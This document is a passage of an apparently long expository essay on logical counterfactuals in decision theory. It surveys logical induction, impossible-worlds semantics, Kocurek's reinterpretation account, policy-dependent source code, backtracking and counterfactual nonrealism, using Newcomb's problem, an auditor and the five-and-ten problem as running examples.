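On the first line, the market's prices link 6 × 7 to 14 + 28 but leave the value of each uncertain, so the conditional price is sensible. On the second, the price of "6 × 7 = 43" is close to zero. A trader can then push the conditional price from 0.1 back to 0.9 by moving another price by less than a thousandth. *Counterfactual Induction*, an online post that proposes an alternative, gives this as a reason not to rely on such prices. A statement's price can also fall before anybody disproves it, if earlier statements in the same series have turned out to be false. The counterfactual may therefore become unreliable well before the check finishes.

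If the price of the supposition reaches 0, the division is 0/0. *Logical Induction* suggests that readers either ignore this case or justify its definition by the principle of explosion. Under that definition, the market would be certain both that 14 + 28 would be 43 if 6 × 7 were 43 and that it would be 42.

If a supposition is consistent with the axioms, conditioning all the prices on it makes the market behave like a logical inductor that had that supposition as an extra axiom from the start. But adding "6 × 7 is 43" to the axioms of arithmetic makes them inconsistent, so this result guarantees little here.

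*Counterfactual Induction* also questions whether people evaluate counterfactuals by dividing probabilities. Someone who wonders how a shortage of Estonian timber would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and asks what happens to pencils, without first estimating the probability that both will change. The post therefore tries to define each statement's value directly within the imagined situation, using the lengths of disproofs, and to let traders bet on these values.

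The values don't always behave like probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and the rules assign a value of ½ to each event and to every group of two or three events. The values of the four groups of three add up to 2, but their probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups. If a market used these values as prices, a trader could buy a bet paying 1 on each group of three, spend 2 in total, and always collect 3. The post accepts values that are more general than probabilities, so an agent couldn't use them in the ordinary formula for expected payoff without further work.

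### Supposing only what one doesn't know to be false

A simpler rule, based on Yudkowsky's remark about Fermat's Last Theorem, is that a supposition is valid until the reasoner knows it is false. Someone who has never tried to factor 3871 can suppose that it is prime and conclude that 11,613, which is 3 × 3871, has only two prime factors. If they later discover that 3871 is 7 × 553, they withdraw the supposition and everything they inferred from it.

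This prevents explosion because the reasoner never works with a supposition and its refutation at the same time. It also explains why 6 × 7 = 43 seems so much harder to suppose than a false claim about a large number. Most adults already know that 6 × 7 is 42. A child who hasn't learned this could suppose that the product is 43 and conclude that seven rows of six chairs would seat 43 people.

But the child's counterfactual no longer works once somebody counts the chairs. What it contains can also depend on which facts the reasoner checked first. Someone who knows that 11,613 is 3 × 3,871, and has divided it by 7 to get 1,659, can work out that 3,871 is divisible by 7, because 3 isn't. Supposing that 3,871 is prime already leads them to a contradiction, even though they have never tried to factor it.

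*Logical Time*, an online post, discusses such dependence on order. If a program proves theorems one after another, we can treat the earlier ones as settled when we suppose that a later one is different. A program that proves facts about small products before it adds large numbers will settle 6 × 7 before 14 + 28, so supposing a different product can change the sum. Arithmetic also allows the other order, in which the sum is already fixed when we suppose a different product.

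The choice can cost an agent money. *Logical Time* considers a predictor that uses a stronger logic than the agent, and so can prove in fewer steps what the agent will do. The agent goes by the length of proofs in its own weaker logic, so it treats the prediction as earlier than its decision and concludes that it can't influence the prediction. Agents that act as if they controlled the prediction can do better.

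To make a decision, an agent has to be able to suppose that it takes each option until it has compared them, but it may learn its output sooner. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million can infer at once that it will take one box. Under the rule, it then can't suppose that it takes both, although it hasn't yet compared the options. The agent could preserve the supposition by deliberately avoiding the inference, much as Slepnev's first rule prevents an agent from proving what it will do. But anyone who did make the inference still couldn't use the supposition, including the agent itself when it later asked whether it had chosen well.

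### Worlds where the usual inferences fail

Philosophers who reject vacuism usually allow the reasoner to know that the supposition is impossible, but limit what follows from it. In 1997 Daniel Nolan added impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals, which uses only possible ones. "If 6 × 7 were 43, the alarm would sound" is then true if the alarm sounds in all of the closest worlds where 6 × 7 is 43, and false otherwise. Nolan also proposed that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one, so that impossible worlds don't affect counterfactuals whose suppositions are possible.

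Berto and colleagues spell out how such a world avoids explosion. In a possible world, the truth of "A or B" depends on whether A is true and whether B is true. In an impossible world, the model simply lists the true sentences, and any list is allowed. One list might include these three:

- 6 × 7 is 43.
- 6 × 7 is what you get by adding 7 six times.
- Adding 7 six times gives 42.

A list of statements that contains a contradiction need not include "43 is 42" or "the Moon is made of cheese", because a list doesn't have to include what follows from its members.

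This means giving up closure, the rule that if certain results would hold under a supposition, then whatever they imply would hold too. Berto and colleagues keep the rule for possible suppositions and drop it for impossible ones. They think we should want this, since otherwise, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining.

Someone in an impossible world who recomputes 6 × 7 gets whatever result that world's list contains. They might get 42 and hear the alarm sound, or get 43 and hear nothing. In a third world, they get 43 by adding and 42 by multiplying on paper, and the alarm plays a song. The logic permits all of these worlds, so the answer depends on which are closest to the actual world.

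Berto and colleagues leave this to context, as they did with the wrong answer to 5 + 7. In a discussion of finitism, the view that there are only finitely many numbers, we might say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime. We would then no longer be assuming that every number has a successor. Baron and colleagues try to give a more detailed way to choose, with their rule of relaxing mathematics until the contradiction disappears. A conversation often makes clear what the speakers want to hold fixed, but an agent comparing two actions may have no such context, and what it holds fixed can decide which action looks better.

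Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, object that many accounts treat all impossibilities alike. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can suppose that it has 50 and still conclude that it would be a metal. If this takes us to a world where any inference may fail, we lose that conclusion for no good reason. They therefore distinguish three layers:

- worlds that are possible in the ordinary sense,
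- worlds that violate the nature of things but obey classical logic, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, and
- worlds that violate logic itself, where any list of sentences is allowed.

The paper proves that its rules of inference derive exactly the formulas that are valid on this picture, and that a computer could decide which formulas those are. An extended version of the system requires at least one world for every supposition, so no counterfactual is true merely because there are no worlds in which to check it.

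Their language contains whole statements but no numbers or operations, so it doesn't determine where "6 × 7 is 43" belongs. That equation isn't a contradiction in form, like "it is raining and it isn't". If we put it in the middle layer, classical logic still applies, so we would have to choose at least one law of arithmetic to give up, since the laws together imply 42. If we put it in the outermost layer, we can keep all the laws, but we can no longer rely on any inference from them.

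One could instead replace classical logic with a logic that tolerates contradictions. Such logics reject the last step of the earlier argument about the Moon, because if 0 both is and isn't 1, the fact that it isn't 1 no longer proves that the Moon is made of cheese. But arithmetic may still fail. If 6 × 7 is both 43 and 42, then 43 is 42, and all numbers are equal, as they were when 5 + 7 was 13. That conclusion doesn't depend on the principle of explosion. Unless the logic also restricts subtraction or multiplication, $1,000 equals $1,000,000, and an agent can't use the payoffs to choose between one box and two.

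### Cutting every route to 42

We could block only the proofs that restore the old value, rather than limit logic everywhere. For example, if we suppose that 1 + 1 is 5, we have to keep this from being combined with the fact that 3 − 1 is 2. Since 3 is 1 + 1 + 1, taking away 1 leaves 1 + 1, so 3 − 1 would be 5.

*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, an online post, represents mathematics as a network with a node for every statement. A line connects two statements if one inference step leads from the first to the second, and a proof is a path through the network. Changing a single node achieves nothing, because a path can go around it. If we mark "6 × 7 is 42" as false, we can still reach "it is not the case that 6 × 7 isn't 42" and use that instead.

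The author compares this with a system that derives the opposite of a statement when it would first have derived the statement itself, then continues as usual. It soon derives the statement by another route and has a contradiction. The same thing happened when a debugger wrote 43 to `a` just before line 1 computed the product again.

The post therefore proposes changing a set of statements at once, chosen so that every proof of the target uses at least one of them. The set should be no larger than necessary. Somebody who recomputes then can't derive 42 again.

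But many different cuts are possible. We could deny sums such as 35 + 7 = 42 and 14 + 28 = 42, or we could keep those sums and deny the equations that connect them with 6 × 7, such as 6 × 7 = 5 × 7 + 7. In the first case, adding 7 six times no longer gives 42 and the alarm may stay silent, but in the second it still gives 42 and the alarm sounds. The author gets stuck here, and suggests that the statement alone may not determine the right cut.

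Directions on the lines would help, because we could then change a statement and only what lies downstream of it, as in a causal graph. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, another online post, describes a way to show that no such graph can work, which is to find two statements that are clearly counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different imagined worlds. A graph without loops can't put each statement downstream of the other. The post leaves open whether such pairs exist. One candidate is "6 × 7 is 43" and "3 × 14 is 43". Each seems to lead to the other, since both products are 3 × 2 × 7, but the first might also suggest changes to other multiples of 6, and the second to other multiples of 14.

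*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on FDT, suggests using the contradictions to choose between suppositions instead of containing them. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two lets us prove anything, including that 0 is 1, while supposing that it recommends one does not. We could therefore reject every supposition that lets us prove that 0 is 1 and keep the one that remains. The essay calls the idea speculative and notes that failing to find a proof that a system is consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. There is also no complete set of axioms for FDT to run the test on.

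The test also finds what a program does even when that is a bad choice. Applied to Soares and Fallenstein's program that always returns Low, it would reject High and Med and keep Low, the worst of the three. It would likewise keep FDT's recommendation if that were bad. And if FDT reaches its recommendation by comparing suppositions, it needs the false ones before there is a recommendation to test.

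### Changing what the words mean

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* also lists several ways to interpret the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might give a different answer for just that pair of numbers. The plus sign might stand for another operation, such as subtraction. "1048" might refer to another number, or the right side of the equation might be in base 16. Most of these change only what a symbol stands for, which involves no contradiction.

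Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, uses changes in how we interpret words to explain suppositions about impossible things in general. To suppose that 6 × 7 is 43, we look for combinations of a possible world and an interpretation of our words that make "6 × 7 is 43" true, then ask what else is true under those combinations. People often reason about how others use words, so this account suggests how we could know what follows from an impossible supposition.

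Kocurek develops the idea partly in answer to an objection by Schwarz. A reasoner who supposes that 6 × 7 is 43 gives that statement a probability of 1. Schwarz expects them to stay certain of the elementary axioms of arithmetic too, because someone unsure whether 0 is 1 could conclude nothing useful. But the axioms imply that 6 × 7 is not 43, and in standard probability theory, whatever follows from certainties is also certain. The statement and its negation would then each have a probability of 1, although their probabilities must add up to 1. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares want to adapt a theorem by James Joyce that derives the rule of maximising expected value from simpler conditions on preferences. The theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent when a reasoner supposes something.

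Kocurek presents the problem with an inequality. "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone:

P(A ∧ B) ≤ P(A),

where ∧ means "and". Suppose we imagine that A is both true and not true, so that P(A ∧ ¬A) = 1, where ¬ means "not". By the inequality, P(A) and P(¬A) must both be 1. But probability theory also requires P(¬A) = 1 − P(A), which would make P(¬A) equal to 0.

Kocurek replies that this argument mixes up two languages. The axioms of probability use "and" and "not" as the theorist understands them, but the reasoner may mean something else by these words in the sentences they entertain. For instance, intuitionistic logicians don't accept that "A or not A" holds for every A. A theorist describing such a logician's beliefs can give the logician's sentence "A or not A" a probability below 1, while the theorist's own "A or not A" still has a probability of 1.

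To keep the languages apart, Kocurek writes the theorist's "and" and "not" as ∩ and −, and the reasoner's as ∧ and ¬. Under the supposition, both of these can hold:

P(A ∧ ¬A) = 1 and P(A ∩ −A) = 0.

The first describes a sentence that the reasoner accepts under an unusual interpretation. The second is the ordinary law that nothing is both true and not true. The axioms of probability all still hold, because they concern only ∩ and −.

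The same method works for arithmetic. Here are three ways to reinterpret the symbols so that "6 × 7 is 43" comes out true.

| Interpretation | 2 × 7 | 7 added six times | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42" and "43" trade meanings | 14 | 43 | silent |
| "×" means "multiply and add 1" | 15 | 42 | sounds |
| "×" means multiplication, except that 6 × 7 gives 43 | 14 | 42 | sounds |

Recomputing the product reveals no contradiction under any of the three interpretations. Under the first, adding gives a result called "43", which is the number we call 42. Under the other two, adding gives 42, but "×" no longer means repeated addition. A reasoner who considers the first and third interpretations equally likely, and ignores the second, assigns probability ½ to "7 added six times is 43" and ½ to its negation, which sum to 1 as probability theory requires.

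The reasoner still can't keep everything that Schwarz mentions and has to give up either some of the axioms or the usual meanings of the words in them. On the last two lines, some of the laws that define multiplication are no longer true of "×". On the first line, all the laws are true, but only because "43" has become a name for 42. Kocurek shows that the resulting beliefs can be coherent. One can still object, as Tump does about the cicadas, that we are no longer talking about the same numbers.

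Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak showed in 2021 that changing interpretations gives the same logic as adding impossible worlds in a simple language of whole statements and counterfactuals, though the two approaches differ in richer languages. With reinterpretation, nobody has to say what an impossible world is. But Kocurek admits that the problem of choosing remains "in a sense", because the range of interpretations is vast and only some are reasonable in a given context.

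Kocurek suggests looking for graphs or orderings of worlds that suit particular applications, instead of one that suits them all. An artificial agent might learn from experience in typical situations which graphs or orderings lead to the best results. That could work when the agent sees how different choices turn out. Learning would be harder if a false belief about an action kept the agent from ever trying it, as happened with the traders whose conditional bets nobody tested.

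The choice of interpretation matters as much in Newcomb's problem as in arithmetic. Suppose an agent in fact takes one box but imagines that its decision function returns "both boxes". At least three interpretations make what it imagines true.

| Interpretation | Agent takes | Predictor expects | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One box" and "both boxes" trade meanings | one box | one box | $1,000,000 |
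| "My decision function" means a different function, which the agent and the predictor both run | both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 |
| "My decision function" means a different function, which only the agent runs | both boxes | one box | $1,001,000 |

All three are consistent. FDT needs the second, which makes two-boxing worth $1,000, and a causal decision theorist would prefer the third. To choose between them, the agent must already know what should happen to the prediction when the output changes, which is what it was using the counterfactual to find out.

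## Can the question be asked without supposing a logical falsehood?

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box, and needs to know what it would get by taking both. FDT has it ask "What if my function returned 'both boxes'?", which supposes a logical falsehood. It could instead ask what would happen if it ran a different program, or if its situation had been different. It could also ask, without using "would", what follows if it takes both boxes, as long as it hasn't yet worked out that it won't.

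### Running a different program

Editing the multiplication routine made it return 43 for 6 and 7 without changing multiplication itself. Schwarz suggests a similar step for decisions, in which the agent supposes that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, rather than that FDT recommends the act. The supposition about the agent could be true, since some possible agents do choose that act. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter.

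Kocurek traces the difference to two meanings of "my decision function". "The winner of the race" is ambiguous in the same way, since somebody else might have won, but the person who did win could not have been somebody else. If "my decision function" refers to one particular function, its output could not have been different, but if it means "whichever function I use", the output could have been, because I might have used another function. Kocurek thinks the second meaning is arguably enough for FDT's purposes. It leads to the same advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. It also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decisions.

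If an agent would remain certain of its function even while supposing a different output, the two meanings lead to the same result, and the agent must again suppose something impossible. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. It might hold for a decision theorist who would follow a favourite theory whatever it recommended, or for an artificial agent with access to its own source code.

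An agent can know its code without holding it fixed in everything it imagines, just as we can know that Bob the rifleman fired and still suppose that he didn't. A proposal called policy-dependent source code applies this to an agent that has read its own program. A policy specifies what an agent does in response to everything it might observe. A program determines a whole policy, so a different policy requires a different program. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A and then takes one box. If it had taken both boxes, its code would have been a different program, B, and it would have read "B". It is odd that what the robot read before it acted depends on how it acts, but the proposal doesn't require us to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't return.

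The simplest choice for B is a variant of A with a single exception.

```
A′(situation):
    if the situation is this one, return "both boxes"
    otherwise return A(situation)
```

The auditor again proves what the agent's function returns and pays $2,000,000 if the act differs from the proven output. The agent runs A and takes one box. To consider taking both, it supposes that it runs A′ instead. The predictor then simulates A′ and leaves the opaque box empty. The auditor must now prove what A′ returns, and a correct proof can only give "both boxes". The act matches the proof, so the auditor pays nothing and the agent gets $1,000.

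Anyone in this imagined situation who runs A will still get "one box", which doesn't conflict with the agent's act because the agent isn't running A. The agent also doesn't need to know how the auditor works. Suppose the auditor normally relies on a theorem that all programs of a certain class take one box. A′ can't belong to that class, or the theorem would be false, so the auditor would have to find a different proof.

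### Does the predictor follow the new program?

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a theory of this kind, which they call FDT′, and rejected it. An agent that follows FDT′ works out how well it would do with each of a set of other decision functions, then imitates the best. They object that the predictor predicts the agent's actual function, *d*. To make the prediction match the act, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like the other function. It then needs to know how *d* would be predicted if *d* behaved differently, which is the problem that FDT′ was meant to avoid.

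Whether they are right depends on where the predictor gets its information. If it reads the code of whoever is about to choose, it will read A′ when the agent runs A′, so it isn't a predictor of *d* in particular. *Decision theory*, an online post from 2009, makes this point with causal graphs. It compares an agent that intervenes on its act with one that intervenes on its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. The predictor scans the circuitry, so different circuitry causes a different prediction in the ordinary sense of "causes", and the second agent takes one box.

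The case is more complicated when the predictor works from an old copy. In Yudkowsky's example, the predictor copies Andy at 7:00 and Andy chooses at 8:00. Suppose the auditor makes a separate copy at 7:30 and proves what that copy will do. If Andy actually takes one box and we suppose that his code changed to A′, the result depends on when it changed.

| Andy's code changes | Predictor expects | Auditor's result | Andy receives |
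|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 7:00** | both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 |
| **Between 7:00 and 7:30** | one box | both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| **Between 7:30 and 8:00** | one box | one box | $3,001,000 |

All three cases are possible. In the last two, somebody tampers with Andy's code after one or both copies exist, so they are local overwrites of a program rather than of a number. Andy can use them to work out what he would gain from the tampering, but he is not deciding whether to let anyone tamper with him. To get a useful answer, he has to suppose that his code was different before anyone copied it.

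If two agents have the same code because both were copied from one file, we can suppose an earlier change to that file. But if humans and aliens wrote the same program independently, even an early change to ours has no effect on theirs. According to *Decision theory*, an agent that intervenes on its innards will cooperate with such an opponent only if those innards physically cause the opponent to cooperate.

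MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, find the same division. Their graphs have one node for an agent's act and another for the rule that produces it. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's rule, so an ordinary physical change to the rule also changes the prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, the two agents have the same source code, and each machine compiles it, or translates it into a policy. Supposing that the code compiled differently on one machine leaves the twin unchanged, while supposing that it compiles differently in all cases changes the twin too. MacDermott and colleagues treat the latter as an intervention on an abstract "logical" variable. If the compiler stays the same, its output for a given piece of code is a logical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing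 a logical falsehood.

To avoid this, *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, another online post, proposes replacing the agent's function with a similar one that returns the desired output, and making the same replacement in every process that depends on the function. The human machine and the alien machine then both run A′ correctly, so the contradiction that worried Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't arise. But the agent must know where to make the replacements, just as an FDT agent must know which arrows to draw in its graph.

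Some predictors contain no copy of A to replace. For example, a predictor that has never examined the agent might fill the box because a textbook proves that A takes one box. If the agent ran A′ instead, it would find the million and take both boxes. The objection succeeds in this case, because to make the prediction match we would have to suppose either that the textbook discusses A′, which changes the book as well as the agent, or that the theorem about A is different, which is impossible.

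Other predictors don't use the agent's program. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that any Newcomb problem staged today would have to rely on statistics. The predictor might know a participant's age, school grades and place of birth, and predict accurately enough for the usual conflict between theories to arise. Giving the participant different code just before the choice would not change these facts. The prediction would therefore stay the same, and taking both boxes, as Neal recommends, would pay $1,000 more.

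Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind would expect, participants can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. Taking one box might then *cause* the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box without supposing anything impossible.

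The auditor shows a limit of this solution. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation, and either way wants the real agent to end up rich. Without the auditor, taking one box is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. Now suppose the agent expects the auditor's envelope to contain "one box". The auditor never runs the agent's function, so the agent can't be inside the auditor's calculation, and its choice doesn't cause the result. Taking both boxes costs $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated but gains $2,001,000 if it is real, so it seems better by $500,500, and the agent again tries for a bonus that nobody can collect.

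### Which program, and who wrote it?

Many programs take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A′ does, as do a program that always takes as much as it can carry and one whose choices don't depend on money. They all get $1,000, so the choice among them often makes no difference, but it can matter when another decision follows.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. After taking one box, the agent can choose between $1,000 and $2,000. After taking both, it can choose between nothing and $10 million. If the imagined two-boxer still wants money, it ends up with $10,001,000. If we know only that it takes both boxes, it might choose nothing and end up with $1,000. The post solves this by comparing policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy takes both boxes and then the $10 million.

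A′ keeps the agent's later choices sensible, since it differs from A in only one situation. But the exception is part of the code, and somebody could react to it. If an inspector fined every agent with a special exception in its program, any alternative to A would look bad, even if the agent could have taken both boxes for an ordinary reason.

One can also ask how the agent came to have the new code. If we replace A with A′ and leave everything earlier alone, the programmers' backup still contains A. Comparing the backup with the running program will reveal a mismatch, like the one between `a` and `b` detected at line 4 of the 6 × 7 program. This mismatch is logically possible, but it means the agent is imagining that someone sabotaged its code.

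Policy-dependent source code avoids the mismatch by supposing that the programmers wrote different code. They must then have had different reasons, and those reasons must have had different causes. Each earlier cause must also be supposed different, back to a chance event, different laws of physics or a different beginning of the universe.

Supposing a different past can also distort the choice. For example, an agent may have often chosen between a left path with $10 and a right path with $5, and learned to go left. If it then supposes that its program goes right despite all that experience, it might imagine a world where right-hand paths usually contain $100, so that its programmers had good reason to make it prefer them. An agent that imagined this world would go right and get $5 instead of $10.

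More experience might not fix this. Suppose there is a series of variant programs in which the *N*th makes an exception and goes right if it has taken at least *N* turns and has gone right on no more than 1/*N* of them. If the worlds that produce such odd programs vary a lot, perhaps one in ten offers an enormous reward. The agent would then find a variant with such a reward at around *N* = 10. Whenever the agent had gone left more than 90% of the time, copying that variant would look attractive, and the agent would go right again.

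Defenders of the proposal reply that the original supposition is even stranger, because we have to imagine that a program built to get the most money correctly calculates that $5 is the most. It is easier to imagine a program that isn't built to get the most money. That seems right, but a world that is easy to imagine can still be a poor guide to the actual one. The agent treats its act as a sign of what kind of world produced it, like someone in the smoking lesion problem who gives up smoking, which is harmless in that problem, because smokers tend to have the lesion. The person who first proposed policy-dependent source code later judged that it worked less well than it had first seemed to.

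### Letting the past or the inputs differ

Philosophers call a counterfactual "backtracking" if it traces a change to earlier causes. According to *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022), if the laws and the starting conditions together determine everything that happens, then something could have gone differently only if a law had failed or the starting conditions had been different. Backtracking keeps the laws and changes the starting conditions, while an intervention keeps the starting conditions and breaks a law.

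The two methods give different answers about the firing squad. With an intervention, Bob holds fire although the captain has signalled, and the prisoner still dies. Backtracking keeps the assumption that Bob always obeys, so if he hadn't fired, the captain wouldn't have signalled. None of the riflemen would have fired, and the prisoner would have lived.

Backtracking suits redundant computation because every check that starts from the same inputs changes when they do. In the version of the 6 × 7 program that reads its factors from memory, `a` could have been 43 if the factors had been 1 and 43, and every check that started from those factors would also give 43.

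The method has a problem of choice as well. von Kügelgen and colleagues use three equations, in which *u*, *v* and *w* are the starting conditions:

- *X* = *u*
- *Y* = *X* + *v*
- *Z* = *X* + *Y* + *w*

In fact *u* = 1, *v* = 1 and *w* = −1, so *X* = 1, *Y* = 2 and *Z* = 2. What would *Z* have been if *Y* had been 3? Something must have raised *Y* by 1, and the equations don't specify what.

| Change in the starting conditions | *X* | *Y* | *Z* |
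|---|---|---|---|
| *v* rises to 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *u* rises to 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *u* and *v* both rise to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

There are infinitely many other solutions. To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a measure of closeness that assigns a probability to each alternative set of starting conditions, given the actual one. If *u* and *v* are equally easy to change, each most likely changes by half. If *u* hardly ever changes, *v* accounts for nearly all the difference, and *Z* comes out close to 3, as it would after an intervention.

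If a law makes *Y* equal to *X*, no starting conditions can make them different. Similarly, the factors in the original 6 × 7 program are part of its code, so no different past could make a correct run of line 1 store 43 in `a`.

An agent whose code stays fixed may be able to take both boxes only in a different situation. Suppose A would take both if the transparent box held $2,000,000 instead of $1,000. The predictor and the auditor would each apply A to the new amounts and get "both boxes". Their results would match the agent's choice, the opaque box would be empty, and the agent would receive $2,000,000. But the agent would learn from this what it would do with a fuller box, and it has to decide about the box with $1,000. If we keep both the code and the amounts, there is no solution in which A takes both boxes. If we let the code change, we are again supposing a different program, along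 with whatever past explains it.

People sometimes backtrack in ordinary speech. Schwarz thinks the natural answer to "What would happen if you took the empty box?" is that you would get an empty box. But if the predictor is very reliable, one can also hear the question in a way that makes "I would find a million" true. Schwarz credits this observation to Terry Horgan. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people backtracked more when asked about the causes of an imagined event than when asked about its effects. An agent making a choice is usually asking about effects.

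*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a post about the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's work, describes a conflict between two natural beliefs about choice. If you had chosen differently, you would have broken no law of nature, and the beginning of the universe would have been the same. In a deterministic world, it seems one of these beliefs must be false. Gallow argues that both can be true, but the post expresses doubt about his argument.

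### Asking only while the answer is open

One can also deny that there is any fact about what would have happened, a view its proponents call counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there are facts only about what an agent actually does and sees. Before the agent has worked out its choice, several actions are possible as far as it knows, and it can compare them with plain conditionals. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot should accept the plain conditional "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did." The counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is much more doubtful.

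The auditor causes no trouble here as long as the agent knows that the proof is correct. If the agent takes one box, the auditor has proved "one box" and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the agent takes both, the auditor has proved "both boxes" and the agent gets $1,000. So the agent takes one box. It reaches this choice without imagining that its code or its past is different, or that the auditor has proved something false. An agent that reasons this way still has to avoid the spurious proofs that mislead some agents in the five-and-ten problem.

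The agent can compare the two choices only while it doesn't know which one it will make. Once it knows that it takes one box, "if I take both boxes, I get $3,001,000" is just as true as "if I take both boxes, I get $1,000", so it can no longer use such statements to ask whether it chose well. The auditor was already in that position before the agent acted, because it had proved "one box". If the agent had asked for advice, the auditor could not have offered a useful conditional about taking both boxes. Two reasoners who know different amounts can therefore disagree about whether a choice was good, and nonrealism provides no common standard for settling the disagreement.

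An agent of this kind also takes account of everything it has seen, so in counterfactual mugging it refuses to pay once it knows that the coin landed tails. Policy-dependent source code compares whole policies, so it recommends paying.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* tries to recover the useful ignorance by having the reasoner set aside some of what it knows until more than one action is consistent with the rest. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million can only take one box. If it sets aside both its choice and what it saw, it could either have seen the million and taken one box, or have seen an empty box and taken both. It can then compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 without contradiction.

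The five-and-ten problem becomes easy too. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. It then expects 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p* dollars, which is highest when *p* is 0, so it takes the $10.

In the discussion below the post, a critic objects that there are so many ways to forget that the proposal hardly simplifies the problem. The author agrees that much remains open, but replies that any choice of what to forget at least produces a consistent situation. In the auditor example, the agent must forget its choice, its own code, and any theorem from which it could work out the result. If it has opened the envelope and read "one box", it must forget that too. If it overlooks one of these, it can still derive that it takes one box, and so has no alternative to compare.
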